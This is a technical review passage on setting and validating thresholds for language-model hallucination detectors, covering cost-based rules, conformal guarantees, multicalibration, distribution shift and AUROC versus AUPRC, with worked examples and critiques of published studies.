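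The cost rule flags an answer when flagging it has a lower expected cost than passing it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed hallucination. If an answer has probability p of being a hallucination, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP for flagging it and p × C_FN for passing it. Flagging therefore has the lower expected cost when p is above C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and if they cost the same it is 0.5. The rule only works if the detector's score is a calibrated probability.

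Youden's J has a built-in weighting of misses against false alarms. Each caught hallucination raises J by one over the number of hallucinations, and each false alarm lowers it by one over the number of correct answers. When 25% of answers are hallucinations, J therefore weights a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm, regardless of how much harm each does in practice.

### Five thresholds from one validation set

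Suppose a validation set has 20 answers. The five hallucinations score 0.90, 0.81, 0.72, 0.41 and 0.17. The 15 correct answers score 0.58, 0.52, 0.30, 0.24, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and, for the remaining four, 0.01 each. The scores add up to 5.05, close to the actual number of hallucinations, so they are about right on average. The target false-positive rate is 15%, and a miss counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm. A range of thresholds will often flag the same answers, so the table uses a round number from the range.

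| Rule | Threshold | Caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 15) | F1 | J | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 0.65 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 18 |
| Fixed | 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 20 |
| Target FPR of 15% | 0.35 | 4 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 11 |
| Youden's J | 0.15 | 5 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 4 |
| Cost | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

The same probe catches 60% or 100% of the hallucinations depending on the threshold rule. The fixed threshold is the worst choice on every measure in the last three columns. The cost rule has a slightly higher total cost than J because J's threshold was fitted to these 20 labels and the cost rule's was not.

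Twenty answers are too few to set a threshold with any rule that fits the labels. If the scores were exactly calibrated, then in a very large sample with the same spread of scores, J's threshold would be the base rate, 0.25, and the best-F1 threshold would be about 0.36. With these twenty answers, they are 0.15 and 0.65. Changing a single label, by marking the answer that scored 0.17 as correct, would also raise J's threshold from 0.15 to 0.35.

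Setting a threshold for a target false-positive rate requires many labelled correct answers. With 15 of them, the rate can only change in steps of 6.7 percentage points, and a 1% target would need at least 100. A detector that meets the target on the validation set may still miss it in use, which is the problem conformal thresholds address.

### The final test

A bootstrap interval shows how much the result could have varied with a different test set. The researcher draws a new test set from the old one at random, with replacement, recalculates the AUROC, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the values form the interval. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) draws questions instead of answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. In the extreme case, if all ten answers to each question had the same score and label,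 1,000 answers would carry only as much information as 100, and drawing single answers would give an interval about three times too narrow.

Retraining a neural network with a new random seed changes its starting weights and sometimes the data split. If the test answers stay the same, comparing seeds doesn't show how much the results depend on which answers were sampled.

### Held-out topics and a reset threshold

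SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's method, follows only part of this procedure. They built 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, mostly by filling in templates from tables. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic with three sets of starting weights. Holding out a whole topic keeps related statements from being split between training and test data. On OPT-6.7b, accuracy at the best layer was 86.4% on the training statements but 71.0% on unseen topics, which illustrates why a threshold should not come from training scores. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy on unseen topics averaged 83.0%, ranging from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities.

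Azaria and Mitchell also tested on sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself, which is closer to real use. The 20th layer, the best on the templates, did worse on these sentences than every layer except the 16th. To reset the thresholds, as described earlier, they set aside about 74 of the sentences and used them only for that. Across the five layers, the average new threshold ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and accuracy on the remaining sentences ranged from 65.0% to 71.3%.

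They set the threshold properly, but they named the 28th layer the best using the same sentences they used to report its accuracy. With about 171 test sentences, the 95% interval around its 71.3% accuracy runs from 64% to 78%, which covers the results of all five layers.

Azaria and Mitchell expected that training on the model's own sentences would probably give much higher accuracy, but they chose not to because they wanted to know whether the model has a general notion of truth. Someone who needs a working detector has no reason to avoid training on those sentences.

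### A test set that also chose the layer

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a small graphics card. It used 400 answers from each of four datasets, half of them true. The benchmarks supplied these answers, so the data included none of the models' own mistakes. Linear probes reached AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000, while methods that compare repeated answers stayed below 0.55.

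Aiersilan split each dataset 70/10/20 into training, validation and test sets, but reported the layer with the highest test AUROC averaged over three seeds and did not describe using the validation set to choose it. The test set has only 80 answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the AUROC is 0.914, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.98 by a standard formula. That interval is much wider than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.025.

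The probes used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Every other method used the threshold that maximises Youden's J, and Aiersilan names no separate data for choosing it. The accuracies for these methods all fit steps of 0.25 percentage points, as 400 answers would give, and many could not come from 80 answers. The J thresholds were therefore probably chosen and scored on the same answers. This favoured the other methods, so it does not weaken the finding that the probes did better. The other methods still did little better than chance, apart from attention entropy on one dataset.

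The fixed threshold made the probes look worse than they were. On a synthetic set of simple facts, the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of 93.3%. For Mistral-7B the figures were 0.998 and 91.3%. When the ranking is that good, a well-placed threshold classifies nearly every answer correctly, and the unused validation answers could have been used to set one.

The splits may also have leaked. Aiersilan balanced them by class but does not mention keeping pairs together, and a random split would put the partner of about 70% of test answers into training. The synthetic set draws on 78 facts with two statements each, or 156 in total, so a set of 400 must reuse facts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) includes a test of a similar probe on questions about scientists, several of them about the same person. The probe's AUROC was higher when the questions were split at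 random than when all questions about a person stayed together. The two AUROCs came from different testing schemes, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

### Rankings that held and thresholds that moved

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, kept a large test set apart, which makes it possible to check how well validation results predict test results. They collected Llama-2-7B's own answers to SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, some of which the passage cannot answer. They used 10,500 answers for development and 5,000 for the test, and trained five probes of different designs. These are the AUROCs, with the thresholds that gave the best F1 on a validation split and on the test set:

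| Probe | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, test set | Threshold, validation | Threshold, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all layers and tokens | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One small network per layer | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Transformer over all layers and tokens | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Transformer within layers, then across them | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
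| Attention across layers at each token | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Cross-validation predicted the test AUROC to within 1.2 points for every probe, but the best threshold moved by up to 0.19. This had little effect on F1, which changes slowly near its peak. The best F1 on the test set was at most 1.3 points above the main reported figure, which appears to use a threshold of 0.5. But a detector that flags scores above 0.47 raises more false alarms than one that flags scores above 0.65, which matters to a user with a limited number of reviewers. The best-F1 figures also slightly overestimate performance in use, because their thresholds come from the test labels.

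The simplest probe had the highest AUROC of the five on about 10,000 answers from the development pool (0.953) but the lowest on the test set (0.744), which shows how misleading training data can be. Salehmohamed and colleagues label the development-pool figure as a diagnostic.

A table comparing the best probe with simpler methods lists the probe's F1 as 0.706, but that is its area under the precision–recall curve. Its F1 is 0.664. SQuAD has several questions about each passage, and the paper mentions balancing the folds by class but not grouping them by passage. If the same passages appear in both the training and evaluation data, the cross-validation and test scores could agree and both be too high.

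### Small shifts in a threshold

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of threshold matters. Their detector, TokenHD, is a small language model that reads another model's solution and scores every token. It does not use the other model's internal signals, but the question of where to set the threshold is the same. They used two thresholds, both 0.5 by default. One turns the detector's scores into flags, and the other turns the averaged judgements of two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, into labels.

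Min and colleagues moved one threshold at a time to 0.45 or 0.55 and recorded the largest change in F1 on solutions that contain errors. This change was between 0.64 and 1.66 points on four mathematics and science benchmarks and 3.37 points on FinQA, a set of financial questions. The average across the five was 1.51 points. They conclude that the results do not depend on the exact threshold.

That holds for shifts of 0.05, but the best thresholds moved by more than that for three of the five probes of Salehmohamed and colleagues, and Azaria and Mitchell's moved from 0.5 to nearly 0.9. The F1 on FinQA also ranged from 57.97 to 63.47, a spread of 5.5 points. The test leaves out solutions without errors, where a lower threshold produces false alarms. Its default results are also 2.0 to 3.8 points below those in the paper's other tables for the same detector and thresholds, a difference larger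 than most of the threshold effects.

Min and colleagues also compare detectors with each one set to pass about 96% of the tokens in error-free solutions, which amounts to a target false-positive rate of 4%. This makes the comparison fairer than a shared threshold of 0.5 would.

### The price of the labels

Advocates of small labelled sets point out that every new model version needs new labels. Azaria and Mitchell had three people check each of 245 sentences with web searches, for a total of 735 checks. Checking 2,000 answers the same way would take 6,000 checks per model.

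Automatic labelling takes less effort but makes mistakes. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of Daniel Bernoulli, who worked in several fields. The dataset lists only one of them, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked as hallucinating. Salehmohamed and colleagues trained their probes on labels from another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their AUROCs therefore measure how well a probe predicts that model's labels, and the held-out test set, labelled the same way, cannot show where those labels are wrong.

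A probe can also score well on a labelled set from one task by using shortcuts. If the model makes more mistakes on history questions, the probe can score well by recognising those questions. Testing on the same mix of questions will not reveal this problem, which appears only when the mix changes.

### Labels with a cut-off of their own

Some labels depend on a threshold before anyone trains a probe. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train on the model's uncertainty, so they don't need correct answers. They have the model answer each question ten times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the group sizes. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, log 10 (about 2.30) if all ten have different meanings, and 0.90 if the groups contain six, three and one.

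A logistic regression needs yes-or-no labels, so Kossen and colleagues cut the entropies into low and high. They choose the cut-off γ that minimises

Σ_low (H − mean_low)² + Σ_high (H − mean_high)²,

where H is the entropy for a question and the means are those of the two groups. Take six questions with entropies of 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0. The rule cuts between 0.3 and 1.6. A cut into equal halves would fall between 0 and 0.3 and turn the fourth question from low to high.

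Kossen and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-2-70B and found similar results, though theirs performed slightly better. For long answers they also dropped training examples between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy, which helped slightly on Llama-2-70B and was unnecessary on Llama-3-70B. So the cut-off does not seem to matter much for ranking, but it sets the base rate of the labels and therefore the scale of the probe's scores. A threshold tuned on one version of the labels may therefore be wrong for another.

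What the labels measure also affects which layers are selected. Kossen and colleagues selected blocks of five adjacent layers by their AUROC on the training task. In Llama-2-7B they chose layers 28 to 32 for predicting semantic entropy and 18 to 22 for predicting correctness. In Mistral-7B they chose layers 28 to 32 and 12 to 16, respectively.

The labels for TokenHD have a similar weak point. If GPT-5 and o3 each judged a solution once, a token that only one of them marked as an error would have an average of exactly 0.5. It would count as correct at the default cut-off of 0.5, but lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would make one model's mark enough to label it a hallucination.

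## The case for thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A detector that wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers in a validation set may flag 15% of them in use. The threshold rules described so far do not limit this gap. Conformal calibration limits it by finding a threshold that, on average, keeps to a false-positive rate the user picks. It works with any detector because it uses only the scores and does not change the weights.

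### Setting a conformal threshold

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a version of conformal prediction for detecting outliers among normal data. For a hallucination detector, the normal data are correct answers. In these steps, *a* is the target false-positive rate.

1. Freeze the detector.
2. Collect n correct answers that played no part in training the detector or choosing its layer.
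3. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. Flag a new answer if its score is above the threshold.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the scores is equally likely. This holds if the calibration answers and the new correct answer are random draws from the same source. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags the answer only if its score is in the top n + 1 − k places, so the chance of a false alarm is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most a.

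The earlier example with 15 correct answers and a 15% target shows why the formula uses n + 1. Here k is ⌈16 × 0.85⌉ = 14, so the threshold is the 14th smallest score, 0.52. A new correct answer has a 2/16 chance, or 12.5%, of scoring higher. The plain rule for a target rate allowed a threshold as low as 0.30, the 13th smallest score, because only two of the 15 scores are above it. On new answers, a threshold set that way would give an average false-positive rate of 3/16, or 18.8%. However, the conformal threshold misses the hallucination that scored 0.41, which a threshold of 0.30 would flag.

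Step 2 matters because scores from training answers would set the threshold too low. The answers should also come from different questions, since further answers to the same question add little information.

Detectors that score every token need one more adjustment, because a long answer gives them more chances to raise a false alarm. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) makes this adjustment for a probe that reads a robot-control model's hidden states at every step. It sets the threshold using the highest score from each successful episode. The same method would work for a hallucination detector that scores each token and flags the whole answer if any score exceeds the threshold.

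Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds for any score, but the choice of score determines whether the result is useful. If a detector gave random scores, a threshold set to flag 10% of correct answers would also flag 10% of hallucinations.

### What small calibration sets allow

With n correct answers, the guaranteed rate can only change in steps of 1/(n + 1), as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) explains for a similar test. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 correct answers. With 98, the threshold would have to be the 99th-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the detector could never flag anything. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so one mislabelled answer can determine it. If 40% of a model's answers are hallucinations, finding 99 correct ones takes about 165 labels.

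The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn, and the user has only one. Once the threshold is fixed, the detector has some true false-positive rate, which may be above or below the target. Across calibration sets, this rate follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution if the scores have no ties. Its standard deviation is about √(a(1 − a)/(n + 2)), from the variance given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For a 10% target, the distribution gives these figures:

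| Correct answers (n) | k | Average rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the true rate is above 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 9.8% | 4.1 points | 27% |
| 200 | 181 | 10.0% | 2.1 points | 16% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10.0% | 0.9 points | 2% |
| 5,000 | 4,501 | 10.0% | 0.4 points | below 0.1% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes. With 50, about one calibration set in nine gives a true rate above 15%.

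A user who cannot collect 1,000 cases can ask for a stricter guarantee that covers the threshold actually in use. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for engineering models, where data on a particular aircraft part may be scarce. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates what such a guarantee requires of probes that monitor AI agents. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, a user needs at least 59 independent correct cases. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest of their scores. It is too low only if all 59 scores fall below the level that 5% of correct cases exceed, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

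The same calculation gives the smallest usable set for other targets:

| Target false-positive rate | Guaranteed on average | Guaranteed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 correct answers | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

The stricter guarantee raises the threshold less when there are more correct answers than the minimum. With 1,000 correct answers and a 10% target, a user would leave about 84 calibration scores above the threshold instead of 99.

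None of these numbers describes how the detector performs on hallucinations, because the calibration set contains none. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* distinguishes whether there are enough cases to certify a threshold from whether any certified threshold catches a useful share of the failures. Answering the second question requires labelled hallucinations.

### Combining several scores

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use conformal calibration to combine several detectors. They observe that the best score varies with the model and the dataset, so a user who picks one in advance may pick badly.

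Their four scores compare 20 answers that the model gives to the same question, and none uses the model's hidden states or attention. Semantic entropy, which Kossen and colleagues trained their probes to predict, measures how the answers divide into groups by meaning. Alpha semantic entropy forms the groups differently. Lexical similarity measures shared wording, and the spectral score treats the answers as a network linked by their similarity.

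The method first turns each score into a conformal p-value,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + n).

If 30 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 0.031. Flagging whenever p ≤ a gives the same verdicts as the threshold described above. But with four separate tests at 10% each, at least one would raise a false alarm on far more than 10% of the questions that the model answers correctly, and on 34% of them if the tests were independent.

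To prevent this, the method sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with

a / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) × j/K.

The method flags the question if any p-value is at or below its limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K allows for scores that depend on each other, and ε is a safety margin for random variation in the calibration sample. With four scores, a 10% target and ε close to 0, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the p-values are 0.020, 0.030, 0.035 and 0.200, so three scores are moderately unusual but none is extreme. The first two p-values are above their limits, but the third is below 0.036, so the method flags the question.

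If the calibration set is large enough, the false-positive rate stays at or below the target with high probability. The required size depends on the target, the margin, the confidence level and the number of scores, but not on the model or dataset. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli chose 5,000 calibration questions to meet this requirement for a 10% target. They used 1,000 in their main experiments, which they acknowledge is too few to meet it.

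The experiments covered four models on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. A question counted as free of hallucinations if at least 18 of the 20 answers overlapped enough with the reference answer. The detector therefore judges whether a model is likely to hallucinate on a question, not whether a particular answer is wrong. The table gives detection power, the share of hallucination-prone questions flagged, at a 10% false-positive rate with 1,000 calibration questions.

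| Dataset | Model | All four combined | Best single score | Worst single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Llama-2-13B | 71.0% | 71.3% | 56.7% |
| CoQA | Mistral-7B | 57.2% | 61.1% | 40.0% |
| CoQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 65.1% | 68.3% | 50.5% |
| CoQA | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 68.3% | 72.8% | 54.5% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-2-13B | 86.5% | 85.4% | 29.6% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 81.7% | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.0% | 86.6% | 57.3% |
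| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 90.9% | 90.4% | 45.2% |

The combination beat the best single score in only three of the eight cases, but it was never far behind. Lexical similarity was the best score for two models on CoQA and the worst for all four on TriviaQA. The combination therefore helps protect users who don't know which score suits their task from choosing a bad one. On two sets of arithmetic problems, lexical similarity caught no hallucinations, while the combination caught between 86% and 93%, though the spectral score alone did better.

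Larger calibration sets made little difference to power. Calibrating on 5,000 questions raised it by 1.2 to 3.5 points on CoQA and barely changed it on TriviaQA. The main benefit of a larger set is a more reliable false-positive rate.

These results do not test the guarantee. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli replaced the first factor in the formula with a value chosen to produce a 10% false-positive rate. They also set the thresholds for the single scores using the questions known to be free of hallucinations. The table shows how many hallucinations each score could catch at a false-positive rate of exactly 10%, and a user who followed the formula would probably catch fewer. Some of the checks on the false-positive rate also used very few questions. One arithmetic set had only 27 hallucination-free questions left for this check.

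When hallucinations are rare, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct flags. *GridAnchor* (2026), a detector for AI agents that run energy systems, limits this problem by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values of all m claims in a batch of messages. The procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most q × i/m, and flags the i claims with the smallest p-values. Under some conditions, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged claims at or below q.

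### Guaranteeing the miss rate instead

The same procedure can guarantee a limit on missed hallucinations instead of false alarms if the calibration set contains only hallucinations and the threshold is near the bottom of their scores. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) does this for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. With n hallucinated answers and a 5% target, the threshold is the r-th smallest score, where r = ⌈0.05(n + 1)⌉, and the detector flags anything at or above it. Rounding r down would have been safer, because rounding up lets the average miss rate exceed 5%, though by less than 0.2 percentage points with 600 examples.

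Sinha's detectors use separate, smaller models to compare the answer with the retrieved documents, rather than reading internal signals. One score measures how far the answer's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, is from that of the closest document. Another measures whether the documents appear to entail the answer, and a third counts the words in the answer that resemble nothing in the documents. The main detector averages the three scores.

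Sinha tested it on one dataset with synthetic hallucinations, made by swapping in the answer to a different question, and on three datasets of errors that language models wrote. The target was to catch 95% of hallucinations:

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
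| RAGTruth | Six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The guarantee held to within about half a percentage point on all four datasets, but on HaluEval meeting it meant flagging every correct answer. On Natural Questions, hallucinations averaged a score of 0.49 and correct answers 0.11, and a threshold of 0.47 separated them completely. On HaluEval the averages were much closer, at 0.33 and 0.30, so the threshold had to fall to 0.06 to catch 95% of the hallucinations. Lowering the target to 80% still left a false-positive rate of 90%.

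Two of the false-positive rates come from few examples. The RAGTruth rate is based on 65 correct answers, with a 95% interval from 77% to 95%. WikiBio has 238 texts, of which 92% contain hallucinations, so its 50% rate is based on at most about 19 correct texts.

The errors in HaluEval were detectable. GPT-4o-mini, asked directly whether each answer was faithful to its document, caught 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct answers. Sinha estimates that to catch as many, the embedding detector would have flagged 78% of the correct answers. A method based on attention weights, which Sinha also tried, flagged every correct answer. But ChatGPT's attention weights are not public, so the method must have used another model's. The result therefore does not show how well a detector would do with the weights of the model that wrote the answers.

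Sinha's method needs labelled hallucinations, which are often scarcer than correct answers. If one answer in ten is a hallucination, collecting 600 hallucinations would require labelling about 6,000 answers.

### Guarantees for groups of questions

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of question. Suppose 10% of a model's correct answers are about medicine. A detector that flags all of those and no other correct answers has a false-positive rate of 10%, which meets a 10% guarantee, but it is useless for medical questions. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend running the conformal procedure separately for each group, and *GridAnchor* does this for six types of claim. Each group needs its own calibration set, so a 1% target for 20 topics would take at least 99 correct answers per topic, or 1,980 in total. Separate calibration is also awkward when a question belongs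 to two groups, such as medicine and law.

Multicalibration is designed for overlapping groups. A score is multicalibrated if it is a calibrated probability within every group on a chosen list, so that 0.8 means the same among medical answers as among legal ones. Users can then trust the score enough to apply a rule based on costs, but unlike a conformal threshold, multicalibration does not directly limit false alarms. In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) at Amazon built a detector that multicalibrates each score before applying a threshold.

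Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, extend the idea to models that write out their reasoning. They ask Qwen3-8B whether its own answer is correct and take the probability of the token "True" divided by the total for "True" and "False". A high score therefore means that the answer is probably correct. The procedure then adjusts the scores:

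1. Divide the labelled answers by score level and by group.
2. For each combination, compare the score with the share of answers that are correct.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by the share of answers in it, and replace the score there with the observed share.
4. Repeat until the error in every group is small.

Fedorova and colleagues automatically grouped the questions by topic, based on their wording. They also formed a second set of groups from ten yes-or-no questions that another model, Gemma4-31B, answered about each reasoning trace, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or seriously considered two different answers.

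One example shows why calibrating by topic alone may not be enough. After the scores were multicalibrated by topic, 87 answers on computer security had scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average score was 0.76 and 75% were correct, which looks well calibrated. But in 34 of them the model had considered several plausible answers, and only 50% of those were correct, compared with 91% of the other 53. A user who trusted every answer scored above 0.7 would accept both groups.

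They tested the method on four sets of questions. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams, while TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between an answer's score and its outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. The second row is calculated from the model's accuracy on each set.

| Scores | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
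|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Every answer gets the average accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Adjusted for all answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Adjusted by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Adjusted by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Adjusted by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, adjusting all the scores together was hardly better than giving every answer the same score. The unadjusted score therefore held little information about which answers were wrong, and most of the improvement came from the groups. The reasoning groups require a large second model to read every trace. Simple text features, such as the length of the trace and the frequency of words like "perhaps", gave part of the improvement without that model. With topics and text features together, the Brier score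 on MMLU-Pro was 0.148.

Even after both adjustments, scores can be far from accuracy on individual topics. In the worst PopQA topic, the average squared gap between the two was 0.096, equivalent to a typical gap of about 31 percentage points. Some of this is noise, because the smallest topics have only about 40 test answers, spread over ten score levels.

### When new questions differ from the calibration set

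The main objection to all these methods is that the guarantee no longer holds when new questions differ from the ones used for calibration, which is common in practice, and nothing in the procedure warns the user. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a spam filter with a 1% target was calibrated on legitimate messages from one archive and wrongly flagged 2.1% of those from another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a similar failure for a method that removes doubtful claims from a model's answers. Some scores still met the target when the calibration claims came from a different source, but only with a large loss of power.

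Multicalibration has the same weakness. Fedorova and colleagues fitted the adjustments on one dataset and applied them unchanged to another. These are the Brier scores for three of the twelve combinations:

| Fitted on | Used on | Unadjusted | Adjusted by topic | Adjusted by both | Adjusted by both, fitted on the dataset in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
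| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.259 | 0.109 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.269 | 0.112 |

Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the PopQA questions correctly and 83% of the MMLU questions. Adjustments fitted on PopQA therefore lowered the scores of MMLU answers that were mostly right, and the adjusted scores were worse than the unadjusted ones. In the other eleven combinations, adjusting by both lists of groups was better than no adjustment. The reasoning groups transferred better between datasets than the topics did, probably because a sign such as expressed uncertainty means much the same on any dataset. But fitting on the dataset in use was always better than fitting on another one.

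If hallucinations become more common but correct answers keep the same scores, a conformal threshold's false-positive rate stays the same, because the threshold depends only on correct answers. A calibrated probability can become inaccurate in this case because it depends on the base rate. New kinds of hallucination do not affect the false-positive rate either, though the detector may catch fewer of them. The guarantee fails when the scores of correct answers change, for example because users start asking harder questions or the developer updates the model.

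The simplest reply to the objection is to recalibrate. A user with a new set of questions can label enough correct answers to set a new threshold, without retraining the detector. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) recommends this before moving a system to a new environment. It also found a warning sign that needs no labels. The method it tested returns a set of possible verdicts for each case, and an empty set should be rare. When the data came from a different source, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. A sudden change in the share of answers flagged could be a similar sign for a hallucination detector, although a real rise in hallucinations would cause the same change.

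Another reply is to weight the calibration answers so that their mix of questions matches the mix in use. Suppose half the calibration answers are to easy questions and half to hard ones, but in use only 5% of the questions are easy. Each easy answer then gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each hard one a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and the threshold is set from the weighted scores. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relation between questions and outcomes has not changed. A new version of the model would break the second condition. Weighting also reduces the information in the calibration set, so 1,000 answers in this example would be about as informative as 550 unweighted ones.

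When questions change gradually, the user can give more weight to recent answers. If the weights fall by 1% per step back in time, even a very long record is equivalent to only about 200 answers, so the true rate for a 10% target would have a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The difference between the older and new answers then limits the loss of coverage, but users rarely know how large that difference is.

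*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses changes in the mix of question types that the user cannot predict. Its method trains a classifier to estimate each new question's type and adjusts the threshold accordingly. In a test on hallucination detection, both this method and the ordinary conformal threshold came close on average to the target share of hallucinations caught, but the ordinary threshold's results varied more from one mix of questions to another. The adaptive method can help only with question types already in the calibration data. The guarantee in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) is similarly limited to changes that the user specifies in advance.

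## The case for comparing detectors without a threshold

The right threshold depends on how a detector will be used, which its designer usually doesn't know. A hospital may accept many false alarms to catch nearly every invented drug dose, while a company that answers millions of trivia questions a day may not. Researchers who compare detectors therefore often leave the threshold to whoever will use the detector and report AUROC, which doesn't require one. Most of the studies described so far report AUROC, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, uses it as the primary metric.

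McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formally defend this practice in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They separate comparing models in general, when nobody knows how serious a false alarm or a miss will be, from choosing a model for a particular use. In a general comparison there is no reason to care more about one ranking mistake than another, and AUROC counts them all equally. In the earlier table of ten answers, the correct answers ranked third and sixth each sit just above a hallucination. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.875. The main alternative, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), averages the precision at each hallucination down the ranking. It rises from 0.83 to 0.89 for the upper swap but only to 0.85 for the lower one. Because AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top, it suits a user who will check only the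 highest-scoring answers.

Some researchers report AUPRC because correct answers often outnumber hallucinations, the reason given in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of metric should depend on how the detector will be used, not on the imbalance. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%. Selecting models by AUPRC mostly improved ranking in the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it worsened ranking in the second. A hallucination detector selected this way could perform better on subjects where the model often hallucinates at the expense of subjects where it rarely does.

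AUPRC also depends on the base rate, because random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the share of hallucinations. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports that a detector called RadFlag had an AUPRC of 73.1% and an AUROC of 37.0% on MedGemma-4B, which hallucinated in 76.5% of cases. On Lingshu-32B, which hallucinated in 44.1% of cases, its AUPRC was 39.3% and its AUROC was 45.3%. RadFlag's AUPRC was far higher on MedGemma-4B, even though its AUROC there was lower and below the 50% expected from guessing.

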